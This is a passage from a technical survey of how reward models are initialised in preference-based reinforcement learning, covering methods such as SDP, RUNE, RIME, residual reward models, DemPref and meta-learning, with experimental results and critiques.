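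On Cheetah-run and all five arm tasks, Muslimani and Taylor also counted the transitions from unsupervised pretraining as bad behaviour, so SDP gives the minimum reward to states that the agent reached by seeking novelty. This assumption is riskier than the one about random actions, because an agent that seeks novelty might happen to complete the task, for example by opening the drawer.

### When low labels mislead

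Random behaviour earns more reward on some tasks than on others. On Cheetah-run, the true reward of the random transitions never exceeded 0.007 per step, and on Walker-walk it stayed below 0.3. On Quadruped-walk, some steps earned almost 1, the highest possible reward, so Muslimani and Taylor's statement that the true rewards are close to zero is wrong for at least part of that data. SDP still raised PEBBLE's return on Quadruped-walk from 350 to 753, so it can tolerate some bad labels. The agent had 500 comparisons on this task, which may have been enough to correct them.

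However, SDP failed on Cheetah-run when Muslimani and Taylor replaced the random data with transitions from a fully trained agent and labelled those zero. They attribute the failure to the reward model learning that good behaviour is worthless. When the teacher gives feedback by comparing clips, two other explanations are possible. One is that the regression flattened the rewards at states that only a fast runner visits and left them uneven where an untrained agent starts. The other is that the expert transitions never entered the teacher's pool of clips, so the teacher could not say that they were good. Labelling the same data with a high reward would help to separate these explanations, because the last two problems would remain.

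The risk is therefore greatest for tasks in which the agent should do little, such as holding a position or keeping a balanced pole upright. A random policy may spend much of its time in good states before leaving them. Because SDP gives these states the lowest reward, the agent learns to go elsewhere. The teacher then judges what the agent does there, and can correct the low reward only after the agent returns to the good states.

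Yu and colleagues' offline results show why wrong labels sometimes do little damage. If a fraction f of the data at a state-action pair has true labels and the rest has zeros, the average label is f times the true reward. When f is the same everywhere, the zeros shrink every reward by the same factor, so the best policy does not change. The labels distort the task only when some good behaviour has a smaller fraction of true labels than other behaviour. Yu and colleagues weigh this distortion against the benefit of more data, which makes estimates of future rewards more precise. In their bound, the error from too little data grows with the square of the time horizon, while the error from wrong rewards grows linearly. Long tasks with very large unlabelled datasets therefore gain most.

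Their tests on a simulated hopping robot include both outcomes. Scores are on a scale where an expert reaches about 100.

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Zero labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 102.8 |

With mediocre labelled data, adding a million random transitions labelled with zero reward made the agent perform much worse, although the same transitions helped when labelled with their true rewards. The mediocre data already covered many of the relevant states, so the extra transitions added little new information to make up for their wrong rewards. Selecting only the unlabelled transitions with high estimated values raised the score from 9.9 to 33.2.

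The last row appears to contradict SDP's failure with expert data. The results probably differ because the agents learn differently. An offline algorithm keeps the policy close to the behaviour in its dataset, so it can copy an expert's actions even when their labels are zero. In the robot-arm experiments of Yu and colleagues, about 60% of the unlabelled data succeeded at the task, and zero labels still worked well. SDP's agent is not kept close to the data and seeks higher predicted reward, so a low reward for expert behaviour gives it no reason to imitate the expert.

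Low labels can also waste useful data even when they are accurate. In *Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that explores with a true but very rare reward and has a store of earlier, unlabelled experience. In their maze tasks, that experience covers nearly the whole maze, and every step that does not reach the goal earns the minimum reward. Labelling all of the experience with the minimum is therefore almost correct, but it gives the agent no guidance on where to explore.

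Li and colleagues did the opposite and labelled the old data optimistically, adding a novelty bonus to the prediction of a learned reward model. Places that appear in the old data but that the agent has not yet visited look attractive, and their labels fall towards the true reward once the agent visits them. Of the methods compared, including minimum-reward labelling, only this one largely matched an agent given true labels for the old data. The bonus applies only to places in the old data, so when Li and colleagues removed all transitions near the goal, the agent never succeeded until they also rewarded novelty in its new experience.

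The agent in these experiments received true rewards as it explored, so they do not test preference-based learning. They do suggest that the choice of label should depend on where the old data came from. A low label does little harm when the data comes from random behaviour, because that behaviour contains little worth repeating. But data from earlier tasks or from a curiosity-driven agent may contain the only known route to a good state, and a low label gives the new agent no incentive to follow it.

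## Keeping uncertainty when all predictions start equal

Many preference-based algorithms train several reward models and use the differences between their predictions to choose what to ask the teacher or where to explore. A constant start removes those differences. If every reward model predicts 0.4 for every state, their disagreement is zero, even though the teacher has not yet answered a question. Bayesian models avoid this because they store the expected reward and the uncertainty about it separately. Neural networks can approximate this separation, but there seems to be no published test of such a method combined with a constant start.

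### How disagreement disappears

Ensemble disagreement is how much several reward models differ in their predictions. To choose queries by disagreement, Lee and colleagues draw a batch of segment pairs at random and compute each model's preference probability for each pair. They then show the teacher the pairs whose probabilities vary most between models. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses this rule in all its experiments because it "reliably resulted in highest performing policies" among the rules in B-Pref.

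Suppose an ensemble has three networks, and their summed rewards for two segments differ by −5, 0 and 5. The networks then give the first segment a 0.007, 0.5 and 0.993 probability of being preferred. The standard deviation of these probabilities is 0.40, close to the maximum of 0.47 for three networks, so the pair would rank near the top by this measure. After every network has been trained to output the same constant, the differences are all 0 and the probabilities are all 0.5. The standard deviation therefore falls to 0, while the average probability remains 0.5.

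If all candidate pairs tie exactly, the algorithm picks at random, which does no harm. In practice, the regression leaves small errors. The ranking does not depend on how large the disagreement is in absolute terms, so a pair with differences of −0.05, 0 and 0.05 could rank first even though the standard deviation of its probabilities is only 0.01. The largest errors may be in rarely visited states, in which case the remaining disagreement is a rough measure of novelty, much like random network distillation. But if the errors are only noise from the last few training steps, the ranking is arbitrary.

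When reward networks are randomly initialised, choosing the pairs of clips they disagree on most favours dissimilar clips, which a teacher can usually tell apart. Two similar clips get similar reward sums from every network, so they can't produce much disagreement. Starting all the networks at the same constant prediction removes this useful preference for dissimilar clips.

Disagreement returns once the networks train on labels, because their hidden weights still differ and they generalise differently. But it may be lowest for states unlike anything the teacher has judged, where uncertainty should be highest. For example, three networks that start at 0.4 might predict 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for a state in a labelled clip, but all still predict 0.4 for an unfamiliar state.

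Dropout has the same problem. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) measures disagreement either with an ensemble or with dropout, which switches off random units in a single network. If the output weights are all zero, switching off hidden units doesn't change the prediction, so the measured disagreement is zero.

### RUNE's exploration bonus

RUNE, the exploration method of Liang and colleagues, pays the agent for visiting states where the reward models disagree. The agent's reward at time step t is

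$$r_t = \hat r_{\text{mean}}(s_t,a_t) + \beta_t\,\hat r_{\text{std}}(s_t,a_t), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0(1-\rho)^t$$

Here the mean and standard deviation are taken over three networks, and β₀ is 0.05. The decay rate ρ is between 0.001 and 0.00001, so the weight on the bonus halves every 700 to 70,000 steps.

Before any labels exist, the bonus measures only the differences in the networks' predictions caused by their random initial weights. Liang and colleagues give each network different initial weights to create this diversity. As in PEBBLE, the first labels arrive before the agent trains on these rewards, but the networks' disagreement about behaviour unlike the labelled clips still comes mostly from their initial weights.

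The bonus is also small, never exceeding 0.05 per step, because three rewards between −1 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.94. With a large initial spread, random peaks in the mean reward would influence the agent much more than the bonus would.

Liang and colleagues compared PEBBLE with and without RUNE on six robot-arm tasks, each with two label budgets. RUNE raised the average success rate in ten of the twelve comparisons, and in the other two both methods reached 100%. On window closing with 500 labels, for example, success rose from 86% to 99%. Each average comes from five runs, and some of the standard deviations exceed 40 percentage points, so the individual comparisons are weak evidence. But chance is unlikely to explain the overall gain, because the direction was consistent. Learning was also faster with RUNE than with three bonuses based on unfamiliar states or unpredictable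 transitions. None of the experiments varied the initial rewards, so they do not show how much of the gain depends on random starting weights.

Liang and colleagues expect the bonus to approach zero as the teacher gives more labels. However, three networks could agree about every comparison while their predictions are offset by −0.3, 0 and 0.3, which would give a standard deviation of 0.24 in every state. The bonus would then be the same everywhere and would not guide the agent's exploration. Subtracting each network's average prediction before computing the standard deviation would remove these offsets. Disagreement sampling compares preference probabilities, so it does not have this problem.

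### Equal expected rewards with different uncertainty

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It gives each trajectory an expected reward and a variance, and each pair of trajectories a covariance, which is high when the two are similar. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) uses a Gaussian process as a reward model. Before the first comparison, the expected reward is zero for every trajectory, as in a constant start, but the variance is not.

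Bıyık and colleagues set the reward at one arbitrary reference point to zero to fix the reward's overall level. The reward's variance is zero at that point and rises towards 1 as trajectories become less similar to it.

The preference model is similar to Bradley-Terry but uses the cumulative normal distribution Φ. Write μ for the expected rewards, s² for the variance of the noise in the teacher's choices, and g for the variance of the difference between the two rewards:

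$$P[A \succ B] = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s^2+g}}\right), \qquad g = \mathrm{Var}(R_A)+\mathrm{Var}(R_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(R_A,R_B)$$

When μ is the same for both trajectories, the preference probability is 50% for any value of g, so that probability alone is not enough to tell which question is worth asking.

Bıyık and colleagues choose the query with the highest information gain. This is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions that individual reward functions would make. It is high when each plausible reward function gives a confident answer but the answers differ. The three networks with differences of −5, 0 and 5 have an information gain of 0.63 bits, which falls to 0 after the regression. For a Gaussian process with equal expected rewards, the gain is approximately

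$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi \ln 2\; s^2}{\pi \ln 2\; s^2+2g}}$$

When s = 1 and two trajectories have uncorrelated rewards, each with a variance of 1, g is 2 and the teacher's answer provides about 0.41 bits of information. If the rewards have a correlation of 0.9, g falls to 0.2 and the answer provides 0.08 bits. Comparing a trajectory with itself provides zero. The algorithm can therefore avoid pairs of near-identical clips from the first question, even though it predicts 50% for every pair. Entropy sampling would give all these pairs the same top score.

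After each answer, the algorithm finds the most probable reward function and estimates the remaining uncertainty from the curvature of the probability around it. In three simulated tasks with up to 200 queries, the algorithm learned the reward faster when it chose queries by information gain than when it chose them at random.

The method does not transfer easily to PEBBLE, which needs a reward for every step in its replay buffer. The method assigns one reward to a whole trajectory, which it describes with two to ten features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the lane centre. Bıyık and colleagues assume few features to keep the computation manageable, and the covariance matrix grows with every comparison.

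### Adding a fixed random function to each network

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, keep the members of a neural-network ensemble apart by adding a different random function to each:

$$\text{prediction}_k(x) = f(x;\theta_k) + \beta\,p_k(x)$$

The function p_k is an untrained network whose weights never change, and β scales its output. Training adjusts only θ_k, so that the sum fits the data. Where there are data, the trainable networks compensate for the random functions and the members agree. Elsewhere, their predictions differ because their random functions differ. For linear models with Gaussian noise, this procedure gives exact samples from the Bayesian posterior if each member also trains on its own noisy copy of the data.

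Osband and colleagues warn that without such functions, an ensemble trained only on rewards of zero may learn to predict zero everywhere. Regression onto a constant carries the same risk. The separate reward networks that Driss and colleagues tested also came to agree after training on the same labels.

The experiments used Q-networks, not reward models. In one task, the agent had to make a move that reduced its reward at every step, up to 60 times in a row, to reach the only positive reward. Ensembles without the added functions failed on the longer versions. With the added functions, learning time grew roughly as the cube of the length, while random exploration needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with length. Penalising the distance from the initial weights, as the neural dueling-bandit methods do, helped very little. On a pole-balancing task with rare rewards, only the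 ensemble with the added functions achieved a positive score.

In those experiments, the agent followed one randomly chosen ensemble member for a whole episode. PEBBLE's agent follows the ensemble mean, so adding independent random functions to its reward models would make that mean uneven again.

Opposite functions would solve this. The reward models could subtract their frozen initial outputs, as in a constant start, and then add p, 0 and −p:

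$$\hat r_k(x) = \tanh\big(f(x;\theta_k)-f(x;\theta_{k,0})+\beta\,p_k(x)\big)$$

Before training, the mean reward is zero for every state because the outputs of the first and third networks cancel, but the networks still disagree. β can be small, since disagreement sampling only ranks pairs. If the three networks' summed rewards for a typical pair differ by −1, 0 and 1, their preference probabilities are 0.27, 0.5 and 0.73, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Every label then keeps a substantial weight, between 0.27 and 0.73, in each network's first update. A single function p can miss differences between clips with equal sums, so a larger ensemble with several opposite pairs would be safer.

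If the algorithm uses regression to make the rewards constant, it should add the random functions after the regression. If it added them before, the trainable networks would learn to cancel them at all the visited states. Nobody appears to have published a test of either arrangement with a preference-based reward model.

### PreferenceEKF

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, track uncertainty within a single neural network. Their method, PreferenceEKF, uses an extended Kalman filter, a standard tracking algorithm that keeps a normal distribution over unknown quantities and updates it after each measurement. A distribution over all the network's weights would need an enormous covariance matrix, so the method works with 200 directions in weight space:

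1. The teacher labels eight comparisons, and the network trains on them for 420 steps.
2. The program analyses how the weights moved during this training and extracts 200 main directions of change.
3. It places a normal distribution over movements along these directions, centred on the trained network.
4. It draws 100 networks from the distribution and picks the query with the highest information gain from a pool of 150,000.
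5. The filter updates the distribution using only the newest answer. The program repeats the last two steps for 60 queries.

Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 datasets of simulated walking, hand manipulation and maze navigation. The scripted teacher gave the wrong answer 5–15% of the time. PreferenceEKF predicted held-out preferences significantly better than an ensemble of five networks and took about a fifth as long.

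The eight initial labels determine both the 200 directions and the centre of the distribution. In an experiment without initial labels, Zhou and Biyik used random directions instead, and PreferenceEKF still predicted preferences better than the four other methods. A reward model can therefore represent useful uncertainty before the teacher has answered anything. However, the distribution was presumably centred on an untrained network, so the expected rewards would have been arbitrary.

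Centring the distribution on a network with a zero output layer would make the central prediction constant, while the sampled networks would still differ. Starting with equal predictions should also suit the filter, because the size of its correction depends on the slope of the Bradley-Terry probability. This slope is 0.25 when two clips have equal predicted sums but only 0.007 when the sums differ by 5. If the initial predictions strongly favour the wrong clip, the filter may therefore barely respond to the correct label, whereas ordinary training would give that label almost full weight.

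Better uncertainty estimates did not reliably lead to better queries. Choosing queries by information gain clearly helped the ordinary ensemble, but it gave PreferenceEKF only a small, statistically insignificant advantage over random queries (p = 0.077). When Zhou and Biyik chose queries by disagreement instead, PreferenceEKF did no better than with random queries. All the methods' reward models also led to similar policies. These policies were trained on fixed datasets, so the experiments do not show whether the uncertainty estimates would help an agent explore.

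### Evidence from robot tasks

The most relevant practical evidence comes from SDP, which regresses the reward model onto zero before the first comparison. Muslimani and Taylor used disagreement sampling on the five robot-arm tasks, where SDP brought significant gains in 11 of 20 cases, and uniform sampling on the other four tasks, where it did so in 12 of 16. The gap could easily be due to chance or to the difference in tasks. Regression onto a constant evidently does not make disagreement sampling fail, but these experiments cannot show whether it makes disagreement sampling less useful.

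Two features of SDP probably limit any harm. The teacher never sees clips of the random transitions, so the networks can still disagree about the newer behaviour that the teacher does see. A poor first session also affects only a small share of the labels, less than 1% on the hammer task (50 labels per session) and 10% on window opening (20 per session).

RUNE's bonus depends directly on disagreement, so the results for SDP with RUNE are also relevant. The combination worked far better than RUNE alone on some tasks, raising success from 4% to 68% on the hammer task and from 0% to 66% on drawer opening. But these gains may have nothing to do with the bonus. RUNE had a higher average final score than plain PEBBLE on only four of the nine tasks without SDP and four with it. Because the bonus brought no visible benefit without SDP, the results cannot show whether the regression weakened it. The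 published p-values for RUNE and SURF on door unlocking appear to be swapped, though this does not change the number of significant gains.

Neither Verma and Kambhampati nor Muslimani and Taylor report ensemble disagreement before and after their regression, and no one else seems to have published this measurement. An experimenter could easily make it by fixing a set of segment pairs, some from the states used in the regression and some from states the agent reaches later, and recording the disagreement before the regression, after it, and after each of the first few feedback sessions. With a scripted teacher, the experimenter could also check whether the pairs with the most disagreement are the ones the reward model ranks wrongly. If that relationship is no weaker after a constant start, losing the initial disagreement mattered little.

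## Starting from an informative guess

Starting from a constant reward removes arbitrary peaks in the predicted reward, but leaves the agent without direction until labels arrive. Some methods instead start from unequal rewards based on the novelty of each state, a designer's rough formula, a few demonstrations or earlier tasks. Comparisons leave many rewards undetermined, so a starting guess can keep helping or harming the agent long after the first labels, depending on whether the guess is right.

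### Carrying novelty over into the reward model

When the first labels arrive, PEBBLE's agent switches abruptly from seeking novelty to following a barely trained reward model. Cheng and colleagues saw performance drop at this point on two walking tasks when 30% of the labels were wrong. They attribute the drop to PEBBLE's reset of the Q-network, because the new Q-network learns from a reward model biased by wrong labels and then guides the policy so poorly that the policy loses what it learned in pretraining.

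RIME, their method for coping with wrong labels, softens the change with a "warm start". The reward model learns to predict the novelty bonus before the teacher answers any questions. RIME first rescales the bonus to fit the range of the tanh:

$$r_{\text{norm}}(s) = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{r_{\text{int}}(s)-\bar r}{3\sigma_r},\,-1+\delta,\,1-\delta\right)$$

Here r_int is PEBBLE's novelty bonus, $\bar r$ and σ_r are its mean and standard deviation, and δ is a tiny number. A state with a bonus 1.5 standard deviations above average therefore gets a reward of 0.5. Throughout pretraining, the agent learns from this rescaled bonus, and the reward model minimises

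$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\big(\hat r(s,a)-r_{\text{norm}}(s)\big)^2$$

When the comparisons begin, RIME keeps the policy, the Q-network and the reward model. The Q-network's estimates are still useful because they match the reward model's predictions, at least until the first labels change those predictions.

The warm start is in effect a guess that rarely visited states are good. This is plausible for a walking robot, which has to move well to reach unfamiliar states, but SDP is based on nearly the opposite assumption and gives exploratory behaviour the lowest reward. The guess also becomes outdated, because the reward model's copy of the novelty bonus stays high until labels correct it, while a real bonus falls as the agent revisits a state.

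RIME also starts out nearly certain that the teacher will prefer the more novel of two segments, because their predicted rewards differ widely. Dividing by three standard deviations gives the rewards a spread of about 0.33, compared with about 0.025 for PyTorch's default weights. The summed rewards of two 50-step segments would then typically differ by 3 to 24, depending on how much the reward varies within a segment.

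### What the warm start adds

The other part of RIME is a filter for wrong labels. It ignores labels that disagree too much with the reward model's prediction and reverses those with a loss above 3 ln 10 (about 6.9), which means the model gives the teacher's choice less than a 0.1% chance. Cheng and colleagues tested the two parts separately and together, with five runs each. Walker results are returns out of 1,000, and Button-press results are success rates.

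| Warm start | Filter | Walker, 10% wrong | Walker, 30% wrong | Button-press, 10% wrong | Button-press, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 749 ± 123 | 431 ± 157 | 93.1 ± 10.6 | 22.0 ± 13.8 |
| Yes | No | 821 ± 93 | 483 ± 144 | 92.7 ± 11.8 | 25.8 ± 16.2 |
| No | Yes | 688 ± 148 | 457 ± 190 | 97.2 ± 4.6 | 64.7 ± 26.5 |
| Yes | Yes | 909 ± 132 | 741 ± 139 | 99.9 ± 0.3 | 80.0 ± 27.7 |

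The warm start has no clear effect on its own. On Walker with 30% wrong labels, it raised the return by 52, but the standard error of that difference is about 95. Adding it to the filter raised the return from 457 to 741. The standard error of this difference is about 105, so chance would produce such a large gap only about 3% of the time.

According to Cheng and colleagues, the filter needs a well-initialised reward model because few labels are available at first. This fits the Walker results, where the filter without the warm start achieved almost nothing. It also fits Button-press, where the teacher gave 20 times as many labels and the warm start made no clear difference. But the warm start's gains with and without the filter (284 and 52) differ by 232, with a standard error of about 142, so five runs are too few to establish that the warm start helps more with the filter than without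 it.

These results also do not isolate the effect of the initial rewards, because the warm start lets RIME keep its Q-network as well. Cheng and colleagues did not test a warm-started reward model with a new Q-network, so some of the gain may come from keeping the Q-network.

The filter also makes a wrong initial guess more harmful, because it can reverse correct labels. Over 50 steps, an average difference in predicted reward of 0.14 per step is enough to reverse a label, and the warm start can easily create differences this large between novel and familiar clips. The published pseudocode applies reversal from the first session. If the teacher rightly prefers a robot that stands still to one that flails in an unusual way, RIME may train on the opposite label. None of the six tasks in the main experiments rewards staying still.

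### Adding a correction to a fixed guess

RIME stores its guess in the reward model's weights, where later training can overwrite it. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, keep the guess separate and add a learned correction:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big)$$

The prior reward r⁰ never changes. The correction r′ comes from an ensemble like PEBBLE's, which trains on comparisons and receives the value of r⁰ as an extra input.

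Bayes' rule leads to this structure. Suppose that before any labels, the reward for each state-action pair follows a normal distribution with mean r⁰ and variance v. The log probability of a reward function r after the labels D is then

$$\log p(r \mid D) = -\mathcal{L}(r) - \frac{1}{2v}\sum (r-r^0)^2 + \text{constant}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss summed over the labels. Substituting r = r⁰ + r′ shows that the most probable reward function minimises

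$$\mathcal{L}(r^0+r') + \frac{1}{2v}\sum (r')^2$$

The penalty applies only to the correction, so where the labels give no information, the best correction is zero and the reward stays equal to the guess.

A constant start is the special case in which r⁰ is the same everywhere. In the three-state example, the teacher prefers a segment that visits A and B to one that visits B and C. With a guess of 0.4 everywhere and v = 0.25, this label moves A to 0.51 and C to 0.29. B stays at 0.4, so A becomes the best state. If the guess for B had been 0.6, it would have stayed at 0.6 and the agent would have sought out B. Comparisons like this one do not correct an error at B, whether it comes from random initialisation or from a designer's mistake.

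In their experiments, Cao and colleagues replace the penalty with a tanh, which keeps the correction between −1 and 1 but does not pull unnecessary corrections towards zero. An untrained correction network has random weights, so the initial reward is the guess plus an arbitrary function of the state. Initialising the output layer to zero, or subtracting a frozen copy of the untrained network, would make the initial reward equal to the guess. There seems to be no published test of either change.

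The bound also limits the difference between the corrections for two states to 2, so if the guess puts the wrong state ahead by more than that, no number of comparisons can reverse the order. The scale of the guess therefore matters, but Cao and colleagues describe their scaling in two incompatible ways. In the main text they subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, which gives every prior a standard deviation of 1. In the appendix they divide only when the standard deviation exceeds 1, and add that this left all the priors in the experiments unchanged. Their hand-written priors for the robot arm are distances of roughly 0.01 to 1, so the first version could greatly widen the gaps between initial rewards and make the predicted preferences far more confident.

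### Three kinds of guess

Cao and colleagues tried three sources for the prior reward.

- **A hand-written formula.** For the robot arm, the prior is minus the distance from hand to object, minus the distance from object to goal. For walking robots, it penalises a tilted torso and ignores forward movement.
- **A formula from a language model.** GPT-5 receives the simulator's source code and a description of the task, without the true reward, and writes a reward function. The experimenters sample five candidates, keep the one that executes best and never revise it. Here the language model only writes code. Using its weights as the starting reward model is a different method.
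- **A reward learned from demonstrations.** Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) trains a reward network to distinguish an expert's behaviour from an agent's. For tasks where the agent observes positions and speeds directly, the network learns from 50 demonstrations.

All three priors outperformed PEBBLE overall on eight tasks, including two in which the agent sees only camera images. The experiments used ten seeds and a scripted teacher. GPT-5's formulas worked best on the ordinary arm tasks, and the imitation rewards on the image tasks.

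The priors helped most when labels were scarce or wrong. With five labels per session instead of 50, PEBBLE's success rate on the arm tasks fell below 60% without a prior, while the hand-written and GPT-5 priors kept it at 85% or more. On Button-press with 10% of labels wrong, MRN succeeded 16% of the time without a prior, 99% with the hand-written one, 91% with GPT-5's and 47% with the imitation reward. With 15% wrong, the rates were 2%, 46%, 49% and 29%, in the same order.

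PEBBLE did not use any of this prior knowledge, so comparing against it shows how much the extra information helps but little about the best way to use it. On Door-unlock and Button-press, agents trained on a prior alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, and adding the correction raised this to 100%.

The imitation reward also takes more training than the learning curves show. The demonstrations came from an agent trained on the true reward, and AIRL then took another million steps, about twice as many as it takes to learn an arm task from preferences.

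Five volunteers also labelled 400 pairs of clips on a window-opening task, where the agent with a hand-written prior learned faster than PEBBLE and succeeded more often. However, the interface displayed each clip's true total reward to help with close comparisons, so the test did not rely on human judgement alone.

The clearest result on a physical robot came from a task in which an arm picks up a cube and carries it to a goal. After 600,000 steps of training in simulation with a scripted teacher, the agent with a prior succeeded in 85% of real trials, while PEBBLE succeeded in none. The prior was the negative of the distance between the hand and the cube. It did not include the goal, but it brought the hand to the cube early, so the teacher could compare clips in which something happened.

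### Fine-tuning a guess instead of adding to it

A designer could also train the reward network on the guess and then continue training it on comparisons. Cao and colleagues tried this on Button-press with the imitation reward as the guess. Fine-tuning levelled off at a success rate of 20%, while keeping the same reward fixed as a prior and learning a correction to it reached 100%.

They found that the gradient fell almost to zero as soon as training on comparisons began, and they attribute the failure to the change of loss function. That change cannot be the whole explanation, because SDP and RIME also switch from squared error to the comparison loss and their reward models keep learning.

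The formula for the gradient suggests two other possible causes. The model may already agree confidently with nearly every label, which leaves it almost nothing to learn from them, or its outputs may be saturated, so that it cannot change even when it is wrong. Recording the raw outputs and the preference probabilities on the first batch of labels could distinguish the two. If saturation was the cause, shrinking the outputs before fine-tuning might fix it. The comparison of 20% with 100% covers only one task and one kind of prior, so it does not show that fine-tuning generally fails.

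### Zero, random and reversed guesses

Cao and colleagues omit unsupervised pretraining, but with a prior of zero, the residual model is otherwise essentially PEBBLE's reward model. It initially learned more slowly than PEBBLE, which they attribute to the missing exploration. The correction network's initial output was still random, so this did not test starting from a constant reward.

The method also worked well with a random prior, which the paper describes as "a random value at the same scale as the residual". It is unclear from this description whether the value was redrawn at every step or fixed for each state. If it was redrawn, the prior is mostly noise that averages out over a segment. Only a fixed value for each state would imitate the peaks of an untrained network.

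One test reversed the sign of the hand-written prior on Button-press. An agent trained on the reversed prior alone failed, but with the learned correction the success rate still reached 100%. The correction network receives the prior as an input, so it can learn that clips with low prior values are the good ones. It ranked nearly all pairs correctly within 50,000 steps, after about 500 labels from the teacher. The reversed prior dominated the total reward for the first 30,000 steps, or about 300 labels, so an agent with a budget of 100 labels might never recover. On Door-unlock, the agent learned more slowly with the reversed prior than with PEBBLE.

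A reversed guess is also unusually easy to correct, because the same change of sign works in every state. Real guesses are more likely to be right in some states and wrong in others. GPT-5's formula for Walker gives half of the maximum reward to a robot that stands still at the right height. It also penalises walking faster than the target speed, which the true reward does not. The correction has to cancel part of this guess before the learned reward favours walking. Cao and colleagues attribute slower learning on the walking tasks to the formula's bias towards standing still.

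### Starting from demonstrations

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, introduced DemPref, which learns first from a person's demonstrations and then from comparisons. It assumes that the reward of a trajectory ξ is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as the gripper's average distance from the goal:

$$R(\xi) = w\cdot\Phi(\xi), \qquad \lVert w\rVert \le 1$$

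At first, all weight vectors w are equally probable. After n demonstrations, their probabilities become

$$p(w \mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_{i=1}^n w\cdot\Phi(\xi_i)\Big)$$

where β expresses how reliable the demonstrations are. The person then compares trajectories, and each answer updates the distribution. DemPref therefore starts with unequal expected rewards but, like the Gaussian process, also keeps track of how uncertain they are.

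Suppose β is 0.02 and the features of one demonstration form a vector of length 50. A weight vector of length 1 that points the same way is then e², or about 7, times as probable as one that points the opposite way. After three such demonstrations, the ratio is e⁶, or about 400. More demonstrations make the starting belief more confident, whether or not they are good. The formula also leaves out a normalising term that depends on w, so a feature that is high in every possible trajectory looks like something the person wanted.

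Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, measured the effect with simulated users. Without demonstrations, the same method took 30 comparisons on a driving task, 35 on a lunar-landing task and 20 on a robot-arm task to learn the weights about as accurately as DemPref did with one demonstration and ten comparisons.

Three demonstrations worked better than one for lunar landing and, early on, for driving. On the arm task, three worked worse than one but better than none. Bıyık and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce on this task, and that several poor ones concentrate the belief further from the true reward. They recommend using a single demonstration. A smaller β would also limit the harm from poor demonstrations, but it would reduce how much is learned from good ones.

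They also argue that demonstrations should come before comparisons. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, but having it first lets the program choose better comparisons to ask about. This argument is sound for one comparison, but for a series it assumes that picking the most informative comparison at each step produces the most informative series, which is not always true.

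Fifteen people then trained a physical arm in two ways, once with five demonstrations alone and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged the arm significantly better at the task after the second method and preferred that method, but did not find it easier to use. Many struggled to steer the arm, and the reward learned from demonstrations alone sometimes made it avoid an obstacle so strongly that it never reached for the goal. The results show that comparisons can correct a poor initial reward estimate. How much the demonstration helped is unknown, because the study had no group that used only comparisons.

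DemPref learns only a handful of weights, so its results may not carry over to a neural network that sets a separate reward for every step. Cao and colleagues' imitation prior is the closest equivalent for networks. It helped less than the other priors on the ordinary arm tasks, because the demonstrations covered only part of the states the agent later explored.

### Starting from related tasks

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, train the reward model on comparisons from earlier tasks. They use model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which looks for starting weights that a few labels can quickly adapt to a new task. Write ψ for the starting weights and D_i for the comparisons from earlier task i. Each training step is

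$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \eta\,\nabla_\psi \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(\psi - \alpha\nabla_\psi\mathcal{L}(\psi, D_i),\; D_i\big)$$

The inner expression takes a trial step of size α on task i. The outer step, of size η, changes ψ to lower the loss after that trial step. MAML therefore does not require the initial predictions to be accurate for any task. If half of the earlier tasks involve reaching left and half involve reaching right, a good start would give both directions about the same reward, but one label would be enough to make the model favour one of them. Its initial predictions could look much like those of a constant start, yet it could still learn far faster because its hidden layers already respond to the relevant features.

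On a new task, the method resets the reward model to ψ after every feedback session and adapts it again to all the labels collected so far. It does not use unsupervised pretraining.

Hejna and Sadigh trained on ten robot-arm tasks and tested on six others, using five seeds and a twentieth of the labels that PEBBLE originally used. Success rates were close to 100% on almost all the test tasks, whereas PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few labels. On three tasks, half as many labels worked nearly as well. The method reduces labelling only for the new task, because it also needs labelled comparisons for the earlier ones. Hejna and Sadigh generated those comparisons from the true rewards.

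A variant that started from the same weights but then trained as usual, without returning to ψ, generally did better than PEBBLE and worse than the full method. Good starting weights evidently help by themselves, and returning to them helps further. Hejna and Sadigh explain that the reward that best fits the labels changes as the agent's behaviour changes, and that adapting again from ψ takes every label into account.

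In user tests, people found clips of the robot arm easier to compare than those from PEBBLE, probably because the starting reward led the robot to interact with objects. A good starting reward can therefore also make later labels more reliable.

In the same tests, pretraining was a disadvantage when the task was to close a door. A robot can do this by slamming its arm into the door, and PEBBLE made some progress this way. The meta-learned reward encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first, and Hejna and Sadigh cite this task as a case where pretraining restricted the reward model too much. They also expect training from scratch to work better when a new task is very different from the earlier ones.

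### Priors that act during training

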